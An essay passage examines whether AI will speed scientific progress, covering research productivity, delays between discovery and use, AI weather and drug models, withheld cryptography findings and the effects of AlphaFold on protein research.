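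This appears to favour new basic research over more use of old discoveries, but Jones's result depends on people evaluating every recipe that new ingredients make possible. Thirty ingredients can already be combined into more than a billion recipes. A laboratory that can test only a million of them would gain nothing from a thirty-first ingredient unless the new recipes were better on average. New discoveries and cheaper testing therefore make each other more valuable, and if there were plenty of untested combinations and few ways to test them, it would be better to improve testing first.

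Reusing old discoveries also yields more where few people have looked. Suppose doctors have tested only ten existing drugs against a neglected disease. With the thin tail, the best would score about 2.3. Testing 10,000 would raise that to 9.2, a fourfold improvement from the same thousandfold increase in testing. A treatment for that disease doesn't have to be better than the best drug for another disease, so each unstudied problem has its own fairly easy gains.

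Jones's evidence for a thin tail is indirect, since nobody has measured the tail itself. If the tail is thin, each new idea is a small improvement, so growth needs more and more of them each year. A constant number a year could sustain growth if the tail were thick, because each improvement would be large. The numbers of patents and academic papers have risen a lot, as we would expect with a thin tail, though people may also have become more willing to patent and publish.

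There is better evidence that old technologies stay useful. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that half of American patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades. More than 80% of technologies ever developed are still used in new patents.

AI could also change which kind of research scientists choose. Bazzichi and colleagues describe two models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills in gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more of that, and only very capable AI leads them to explore further from what is known. In these models, moderately capable AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Very capable AI can slow growth, because the new discoveries are further apart and less is known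 about the areas between them.

### Weaker researchers or worse markets

Some economists accept that research productivity fell but doubt that the depletion of easily found ideas explains the whole decline. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) attributes a substantial part of it to less able people becoming researchers as the share of American workers in research tripled after the 1960s.

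Ability is hard to observe, so they inferred it from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who only just choose research are less able than the average researcher. Using a model that fits this and other patterns, they estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. The estimate assumes that ability follows a particular statistical distribution and that pay reflects ability, though a scientist's pay can also depend on the employer or how fashionable the subject is.

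This kind of decline stops when the share of workers in research stops rising, but depletion would continue. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, or half a percentage point higher in one standard model, which is equivalent to cutting β almost in half. A halving of ability would still explain only part of the eightfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured between the 1960s and the 2000s, leaving about a fourfold fall to explain.

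Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by counting patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They followed the patenting of all American firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research rose, and they found no systematic decline in patenting after allowing for research effort. They did find a decline in the part of firms' growth that patents did not account for.

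According to Asterisk, a 2025 version of the paper found that the average firm's patents per dollar of research had risen by 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of the increase. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Yet investors valued the average patent less than before.

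Asterisk concludes that ideas are as easy to find as ever but that markets have become worse at rewarding them. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms took market share from more productive ones. If markets are the main problem, AI could speed up discovery for some time without running out of easily found ideas, but the discoveries would raise living standards less until more productive firms could expand.

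The weak point in this argument is its reliance on patents. A patent shows that an examiner accepted an invention as new, but gives little idea of how much the invention improved anything. Companies can split one invention into several patents or collect patents to bargain with rivals, and American courts became friendlier to patent owners in the 1980s. The breakthrough measure is better than a simple count, but it would also give high scores to patents on fashionable subjects, because many later patents will resemble them. Most findings in basic research never become patents, so Fort and colleagues' results give little evidence about whether fundamental discoveries are getting harder.

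Fort and colleagues' results may also be compatible with depletion. In Jones's thin-tailed model, people find more and more improvements, each smaller than the last. A firm could then get as many patents from its research as before and still grow more slowly. Fort and colleagues found a fairly steady relationship between the growth rates of a firm's patents and its productivity, but a rise from 1,000 patents to 1,100 is the same growth rate as a rise from 10 to 11. Each patent could therefore be worth less than before, as stock prices seem to indicate.

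Markets can't easily explain the decline in chip research productivity either. Slow adoption could make crop research look unproductive, because yields stay low if farmers don't buy a better seed. But the number of transistors on the most advanced chips depends on what manufacturers can make, and hardly at all on which firms have the largest market share. Depletion is probably real, but β = 3.1 probably overstates it for the economy as a whole.

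### New instruments and new fields

Even if each field runs out of easy discoveries, science as a whole may not, because people also open new fields. In January 1610 Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter and within days found moons that no one had reported before. Earlier astronomers had missed them for lack of a telescope rather than lack of intelligence, and anyone with a good enough telescope could find them easily. A new instrument can therefore add to the supply of easy discoveries.

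Bloom and colleagues considered the same possibility for technology. Perhaps each technology, such as steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors or gene editing, eventually runs into diminishing returns, while new fields keep the whole economy's research as productive as ever. They answered that a constant number of researchers should then have been enough to keep the economy growing at a constant rate. But the number rose 23-fold and growth did not speed up, so new fields have not opened fast enough to make up for the decline in old ones.

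This answer is convincing about the past, but AI might open new fields faster. In the equation, a new instrument raises a, which sets how much a given effort yields. With β at 3.1 and effort held fixed, a would have to double about every 14 years to keep ideas growing at 1.65% a year. The boost from a single tenfold rise in a would fade in the same way as the boost from a tenfold rise in effort, so sustaining growth would take a steady stream of new instruments.

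The data show signs of temporary recoveries. The productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first. Overall American research productivity also rose slightly in the 1990s, when growth picked up during the computer boom, before falling again.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for such cycles in 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They counted a noun as an idea in use if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, but declined after each jump. The number of nouns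 in use also rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough, then later fell below it. The fall was slight after AlexNet and sharp after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues report a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules, and after AlphaFold.

Lu and colleagues blame researchers crowding into the same field. About 54% of the 918,862 subfield changes by computer scientists in their data were moves into AI, which left fewer people working on other ideas that the next breakthrough might need. The economists' equation attributes rising costs to how much people have already found. If Lu and colleagues are right, costs also rise because so many researchers are searching in the same place, and universities and funders could counter that by supporting unfashionable work.

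Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas, though. A word can drop out of use because researchers have solved the problem it described or because they now call it something else. The sharp decline after the Transformer also came in the years before ChatGPT, when language models were improving very quickly, so a field can evidently make rapid progress while its vocabulary shrinks.

### Is fundamental science finite?

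The science journalist John Horgan made a much stronger claim in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. He argued that fundamental science is finite, as the exploration of the Earth's surface was, and that scientists had already made most of its great discoveries, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity and quantum mechanics. He thought later scientists could fill in details, find applications, or speculate about questions that no experiment could answer.

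In the equation with β at 3.1, a tenfold rise in effort leaves the stock of ideas 2.1 times as large, however much people already know. If Horgan is right, extra effort in fundamental science must eventually yield almost nothing, and AI would make that happen sooner. The economic record can't show whether the equation or Horgan is right, because research productivity would fall in both cases and the difference might become visible only when science was nearly finished. The record also mostly concerns technology, while Horgan's claim is about the laws and mechanisms beneath it.

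Nobel prizes offer some evidence about fundamental science. According to *Science is getting harder*, before the 1970s about 90% of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the average share had fallen to about 50%. This could mean that recent discoveries are less impressive, but it could also mean that discoveries now wait longer for a prize, since many more scientists compete for the same few prizes and no more than three people can share one.

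People have also wrongly believed that a science was nearly complete. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that physicists had firmly established most of the grand underlying principles of physics. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the year after that, and relativity and quantum theory soon followed. Michelson's mistake shows how hard it is for scientists to judge whether their own field is nearly complete. It doesn't prove Horgan wrong, because a finite list of discoveries would still end at some point.

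Even if fundamental science ended, applied research could continue for a very long time. A hundred basic discoveries can be combined into about 10^30 possible recipes, far more than anyone could test. There would still be a ceiling on how good those recipes could be. In the thin-tailed example, the best of them all would score about 69, a little over three times the best score among the first billion.

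## How long discoveries take to be applied, and what AI changes

A discovery is worth little until somebody uses it. The idea production function leaves out the delay between discovery and use, so it makes the benefits of faster discovery seem to arrive sooner than they do. If discoveries take 20 years to reach most of their users, the extra discoveries made in 2027 won't reach most of their users until 2047.

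AI could also shorten the delay. If the delay fell from 20 years to 10, people could use ten more years of discoveries. After that, new uses would arrive only as fast as new discoveries, so the gain would be a one-time increase. If ideas grow by 1.65% a year, roughly the rate in Bloom and colleagues' US data, the stock of ideas in use would end up about 18% larger than with the 20-year delay. If AI had raised that growth to 5% a year, the stock would end up about 63% larger, so shortening the delay matters more when discovery is faster.

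### Seven years or twenty

Economists' estimates of the delay differ mostly because they measure it from and to different points. *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) counted academic papers by field, gave a field more weight in industries that employed more of its scientists, and tested how well the totals explained later productivity in manufacturing. The effect came about 20 years after the research. The lag was about 10 years for academic work on technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through spillovers from another.

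For *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms. They estimated that about 11% of their firms' new products would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years. On average, about seven years passed between the last academic finding that such a product needed and its first sale. Bigger firms took longer. Mansfield's equation gives about 6 years for a firm with $1 billion in yearly sales and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion.

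The 15-year limit makes this average too low, because it excludes any product based on older science. Mansfield also measured the delay until a product's first sale, while Adams measured the delay until a whole industry became more productive. A product could easily take seven years to reach the market and another 13 to change its industry, so the two results are compatible. Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994 and found similar shares of products. The delay had become significantly shorter, according to a summary on AcaWiki.

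Most science is further from any product than the findings those executives had in mind. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance using the citations in 4.8 million American patents and 32 million scientific articles. They counted a paper as one step from technology if a patent cited it, two steps if no patent cited it but a one-step paper did, and so on. About 80% of papers with at least one citation were linked to a patent, typically through two to four steps. These links don't prove that the invention needed the earlier science, since people also cite papers out of courtesy or for background.

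Each step takes time, because somebody has to read the paper, build on it and publish. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) found that citations between universities, and between universities and firms, most often appeared about three years after the original paper. At that pace, three steps take roughly nine years. An AI system that led an inventor straight to the distant paper could let them skip some of these steps, if the work in between wasn't necessary.

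### Seventeen years in medicine

People usually put the delay in medicine at 17 years, a figure from a 2000 article by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) found that the article had been cited 2,237 times, and that more than half of the 135 recent citing papers they checked repeated the figure.

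Balas and Boren got 17 years by adding up other people's estimates for separate stages. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) points out that one of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, which makes the total 17 to 23 years.

The article also contains a less-cited original calculation. In nine areas of medicine, the use of a treatment rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark study, which would bring it to 50% in 15.6 years. That figure is 50 divided by 3.2, so it assumes that use starts at zero and rises at a constant rate. Findings took 6.3 of those years to reach reviews and textbooks, and 9.3 to get from there into practice.

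Other researchers have also arrived at 17 years, but they measured something else, and the agreement looks like a coincidence. One group traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The four generations spanned between 13 and 21 years, and exactly 17 in three cases. Another study found that drugs went on sale an average of 28 years after the science that made them possible, with a range from 11 to 67. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) say in *Does It Really Take 17 Years* that nobody knows whether any of these figures still holds now that doctors have the internet. They plan to trace how long 159 reports of trials in kidney patients took to influence treatment guidelines.

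A shorter delay would be worth a lot. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British research on heart disease give a yearly return of 9% on the money spent if the delay is 17 years, 13% if it is 10 years, and 6% if it is 25 years. But some of the delay protects patients from unproven treatments. For 25 years, doctors gave many heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution, without evidence that it worked.

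### Where the time goes

These totals don't show which steps are slow. *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that researchers have paid little attention to the question. The table divides the delay into seven parts, which often overlap.

| Part of the delay | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the result | Searching papers for findings that fit a problem | Finding results that nobody has published |
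| Understanding it | Explaining the work and repeating calculations | Learning skills at the bench |
| Engineering | Simulating and ranking designs | Building prototypes and wearing them out |
| Testing | Choosing candidates, finding volunteers, writing up | Waiting for a disease to respond |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Meeting legal requirements for evidence |
| Investment | Estimating costs and demand | Raising money and building factories |
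| Adoption | Training users and spotting who would benefit | Replacing equipment and changing budgets |

AI helps most with the stages in the upper rows, which in medicine are probably the shorter part. In studies listed by Morris and colleagues, new drugs took about 11.5 years to go from the making of the molecule to approval in the United States, and about 7.5 years from the first tests in people to approval. The two figures cover different drugs, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the time before human testing, about four years. Even if AI eliminated those four years, the total time would fall by only about a third.

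AI could also save some time after a trial ends. In a set of American AIDS trials, researchers typically took 1.4 years to submit a paper after finishing a trial, and the journal took another 0.8 years to publish it. Much of that time went to analysis, writing and review, which AI can speed up without anyone giving patients a drug sooner than is safe.

Money and law can matter more than either. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how the time from research to application might fall from 17 years to 17 months. In December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. AI contributed little to this speed. But the vaccine relied on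 a way of modifying RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005, so the delay from basic discovery to use was still 15 years.

### Hurricane forecasts in three years

AI has reached users quickly in weather forecasting. AI weather models have existed in some form since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) launched an experimental tropical cyclone model on June 12, 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations later that month. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult, its operations chief told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

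The model was good from the start. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025 it predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that by early September 2026 its five-day forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones. A paper in *Nature* that August reported that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which Google DeepMind (2026) equates to about a decade of progress. Forecasters had been using the model for more than a year before the paper appeared.

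Several of the slow steps hardly applied. The center issues a new forecast every six hours and can check it against what the storm did within five days. It issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic alone in 2025, fewer than usual. Testing was safe because forecasters could run the new model alongside the old ones without relying on it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about such tools and building trust in them. No regulator had to approve the model, and a single organisation could adopt it for the whole country.

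Forecasters also use DeepMind's model even though nobody can say why it is right. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). They can accept this because they have the model's record and can check it against other models. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model did worse than the center's blended forecast on the storm's strength.

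People also remain part of the process because AI models' predictions can change sharply from one run to the next, and a town can't begin an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

Three years is much shorter than Mansfield's seven, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The three years are counted from when a working type of model already existed, and the neural networks behind it go back decades. The model also learned from decades of weather records that older, physics-based models had helped to compile. The example shows how fast an organisation can adopt a tool when testing is cheap and errors show up quickly, but it shows little about how long a new finding about the atmosphere would take to become useful.

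### Drugs that AI designed

Drug development has almost none of these advantages. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the AI-designed drug that has gone furthest in testing of this kind. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose a protein to block, called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says it had a candidate drug by early 2021, about 18 months after choosing the protein.

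The trials have taken much longer. The phase 2a results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors in China had given 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to see whether the drug was safe. They also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The disease normally makes that volume shrink, so an increase would be remarkable.

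But the result is very uncertain because the trial had so few patients. The statistical ranges for the drug (11 to 186 millilitres) and the placebo (−116 to 76 millilitres) overlap. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. Side effects occurred in 83% of patients on the highest dose and 71% on placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

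Insilico announced a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*), and on September 9 Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose. By then, more than five years had passed since the company chose the molecule. Trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year. If this one does too, it cannot produce full results before autumn 2027.

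The company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The word "generative" matters because a drug found with some help from machine learning, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, had already succeeded in phase 3 trials by the end of 2025. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger found it mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind. On December 3, 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given another candidate, ISM9528, to people for the first time. The healthy volunteers included the company's founder and chief executive.

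A few successes don't show how well AI-designed drugs do on average. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-designed molecules that had completed phase 1, which mostly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small and old, but they suggest that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which protein to target. That choice depends on understanding how a disease works, so better basic research might improve it more than better molecule design would.

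If AI learns to choose better targets, patients will get more drugs, but not much sooner. Suppose companies start ten drugs a year in human trials and one in ten succeeds after 7.5 years. If AI raises that to two in ten, twice as many drugs reach patients each year, but each still takes 7.5 years. Repurposed drugs take less time because they can skip some early safety trials.

### Who can use a discovery

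The delays discussed so far end when someone first uses a discovery, but most of the benefit comes when other people use it too. There are signs that knowledge now spreads more slowly between American companies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Washington think tank EIG, cites work by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates. In their model, each industry has a leading firm and a follower, which can catch up by doing its own research or by learning from the leader. If learning from the leader gets harder, followers fall behind and give up, and leaders can charge more and need to innovate less.

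Akcigit and Ates compared slower spread of knowledge with other possible explanations for economic trends since about 1980, including changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. Slower spread best matched the whole set of trends, which includes higher profit margins, fewer new firms and bigger market shares for leaders. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the slowdown from its supposed effects and did not measure the spread of knowledge directly. Such a slowdown would help explain why firms grow more slowly even though, as Fort and colleagues found, they produce as many patents for their research as before.

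AI could narrow or widen the gap between leading firms and their followers. A small firm with a good model can understand a technical paper without employing a specialist, which should help it catch up. But a leading firm has more private data and can buy more computing power. The blogger cpwalker argues in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that faster discovery will become self-reinforcing only if institutions give people access to the results and reasons to share their data. The essay draws on the historian Joel Mokyr, who partly attributes the Industrial Revolution to new ways of passing useful knowledge between scholars and craftsmen.

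AI companies can use their best models before anyone else has them, which gives them an unusual choice. A company whose model finds a better battery material might publish it, patent it, or say nothing and start making batteries. Google took the first option with its weather model, announcing in *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) that it was releasing the model openly to researchers around the world. Arrow's argument about basic research suggests that companies will be less willing to share results they can sell. Outsiders can't measure how much companies withhold, so the public record may understate how fast AI is making discoveries and overstate how soon others can benefit.

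### Weaknesses in encryption

Companies sometimes withhold discoveries for security rather than profit. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography". While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the American government before publishing the statement, which named no algorithms and left out their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

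The argument for withholding rests on the delays described above. An attacker can use a published method as soon as someone turns it into software, whereas defenders have to replace the encryption in millions of websites, bank cards and machines, which takes years. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than it should be. Major browsers stopped trusting it for websites only around 2017, when researchers first produced two different files for which it gave the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably need longer.

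Secrecy has drawbacks, though. Engineers who don't know which algorithms are weak can't decide what to replace first. Cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is or whether a related method has the same flaw. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published results on lattice cryptography, a different family of methods, and outside experts could examine them at once. A panel found that the attack did not break the American standards, though it expected the attack to improve. For the withheld results, the public has to trust two companies and the governments they have briefed, and intelligence agencies may have a use for those results.

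Discoveries may not stay secret for long either. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented what is now the best-known method of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three academics in Massachusetts invented and published the same method in 1977, and much of online commerce later came to depend on it. The public therefore got the idea only four years late, even though few people were working on such problems then. Two companies have now found weaknesses at about the same time, and other laboratories are probably only months behind them.

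That makes a short delay easier to justify than a long one. The companies could name the affected algorithms well before publishing the methods, so that defenders would know where to start. The names would also help attackers somewhat, because a weakness is easier to find once people know it exists, but they would help much less than the methods would. If other laboratories are likely to find the weakness anyway, the warning is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

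## AlphaFold: an AI result that other scientists apply

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its best-known scientific result, free of charge. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised model (an AI system trained for one scientific task) that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the release included hundreds of thousands of its predictions. By November 2025 more than 35,000 papers had cited it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Economists have studied scientists' use of AlphaFold 2 more closely than their use of any other AI result of this kind.

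### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can hold. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from an organism's DNA, and databases now contain hundreds of millions of sequences. Finding a shape by experiment is much harder. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that it takes months or years, can cost $100,000 or more, and has been done for fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

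For about half a century, biologists tried to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They could not test every possible shape, because even a chain of 100 amino acids can fold in so many ways that trying them all, at the speed at which molecules vibrate, would take longer than the age of the universe.

AlphaFold 2 gets most of its information from evolution. Suppose the 12th and 85th amino acids of a protein touch when it folds. If a mutation makes the 12th bigger, the protein may stop working unless the 85th gets smaller. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 lines up a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, and a neural network uses such patterns to work out which parts are close together. It then refines a three-dimensional model in several rounds. It can also use the known structure of a related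 protein, but is nearly as accurate without one. DeepMind trained the network on more than 100,000 experimental structures and then on some of its own most confident predictions.

Researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures since 1994 in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction places close enough to its true position. Up to 2016, winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. The judges had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

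### What the database contains

The July 2021 release contained the code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database had more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein then known. DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons, as well as very short and very long chains.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Biologists usually trust the path of the chain where the score is above 70, and finer details too where it is above 90. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) notes that many predictions have long stretches below 70, especially for eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Some of these stretches have no fixed shape to predict.

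Hill and Stein cite a comparison of AlphaFold's predictions with about 100 experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. According to Berkeley Lab, the team that made the comparison concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

Even an accurate prediction usually shows a protein alone and in one shape, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug binds to them. For the few known proteins that switch between two stable folds, AlphaFold 2 by default predicts only one, according to *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025). AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. But a company that knows how a molecule fits a protein still has to find out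 whether blocking that protein would help a patient.

### Structural biologists kept experimenting

Hill and Stein found no fall in experimental work on protein structures after AlphaFold's release, although AlphaFold can predict in minutes a structure that may take a laboratory years to determine. They studied 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. Laboratories were not just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release. Some experimenters may have carried on because this was the work they were trained to do. But leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still found them useful.

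Experimenters used the predictions. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way to determine a protein's structure, they scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein and work backwards to its shape. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative in the archive, they used this shortcut in just under half of cases before AlphaFold and about 70% afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the starting structures they listed for proteins without a close relative came from AlphaFold, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

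In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) asked which proteins laboratories chose to study. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They then compared how experiments on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after 2021. The table shows the estimated difference between a protein that AlphaFold predicts confidently in full and one with no confidently predicted part. The figures come from the June 2026 version of the paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November.

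| Structures deposited | Difference after 2021 |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein | +41% |
| Proteins with a biologically relevant partner molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Folds that nobody had seen before | −62% |

Mohnen and Gans explain this pattern by what each experiment adds. The first structure of a protein mainly reveals its basic shape, which AlphaFold has often predicted already. Later experiments can start from that shape and investigate what AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict, such as how the protein moves or what it binds to.

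The 41% rise in all structures is a difference between groups of proteins, so it is compatible with Hill and Stein's steady total. The comparison is also extreme. AlphaFold confidently predicts 87% of the average protein, so very few proteins have a confidently predicted share near zero. The difference between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins was 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of solved proteins.

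The estimate for all structures also depends heavily on statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, deposits rose most for proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to better electron microscopes, which made large proteins and those in cell membranes easier to study. The rise in additional structures of proteins that had already been solved is more convincing, because it appears in the raw figures too.

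Researchers did not solve the structures of more individual proteins for the first time after AlphaFold. For proteins whose structures were fully predicted, the estimated yearly chance of a first solved structure fell by 31%, but part of that decline began before AlphaFold. The proteins that researchers did solve for the first time were more often similar to ones already solved.

According to Hill and Stein's summary, Jerry Qian's 2026 paper "AI in the Lab" compares proteins within narrow classes and finds that structural biologists moved away from those whose structures AlphaFold predicted with the most confidence. The shift was strongest for proteins that few other scientists needed. Mohnen and Gans note that Qian's result concerns X-ray work on proteins with very high confidence scores, where a prediction is most likely to make the experiment unnecessary. The increase they found in their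 own study is clear only for electron microscopy. So AlphaFold may replace some experiments and encourage others, even within structural biology.

### The scientists who use it

Another way to measure AlphaFold's effect is to compare scientists who use it with those who don't. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) did this for the Innovation Growth Lab in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, using 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. They compared work that used AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology and with work that built on other recent advances in the field, some of them also AI.

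An Innovation Growth Lab evaluation found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than the comparison group, and more of those structures were of unusual proteins. However, they published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, though the lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

This finding about unusual proteins seems to contradict Mohnen and Gans. But the figures on starting structures show that researchers who already study unusual proteins have the most to gain from AlphaFold, so they may be more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers, but acknowledge they cannot prove AlphaFold caused the difference. They also infer use from citations, which overstates how many people rely on the tool. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins instead, which avoids the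 bias that arises because researchers choose whether to adopt AlphaFold.

Free access to AlphaFold doesn't ensure that all scientists can make equal use of it. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, finds that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold 2 successfully in their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. Laboratories also needed new skills. After the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018, academic protein-prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists, according to Hill and Stein's summary of a 2024 paper by Gabriel Cavalli.

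### Other biologists turned to neglected proteins

Most of the possible benefit is to people outside structural biology who need protein structures but don't produce them. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, wanted to know how sperm and eggs join. Her team knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

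Hill and Stein tested whether such cases were common. They compared 502,791 proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021 with 43,855 that had one. Predictions gave scientists a lot of new information about the first group and little about the second. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein, excluding those that reported structures.

From 2022 to 2024, papers about the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. This increase appeared in research on what proteins do, how cells make them and how they contribute to disease. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) also concludes that AlphaFold widened the range of research, and suggests that AI's effects depend on where it adds the most information.

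The shift was modest. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had about 8.8 times as many papers as the average unsolved one. Afterwards, the ratio was still about 7.6 on the measure with the smallest effect.

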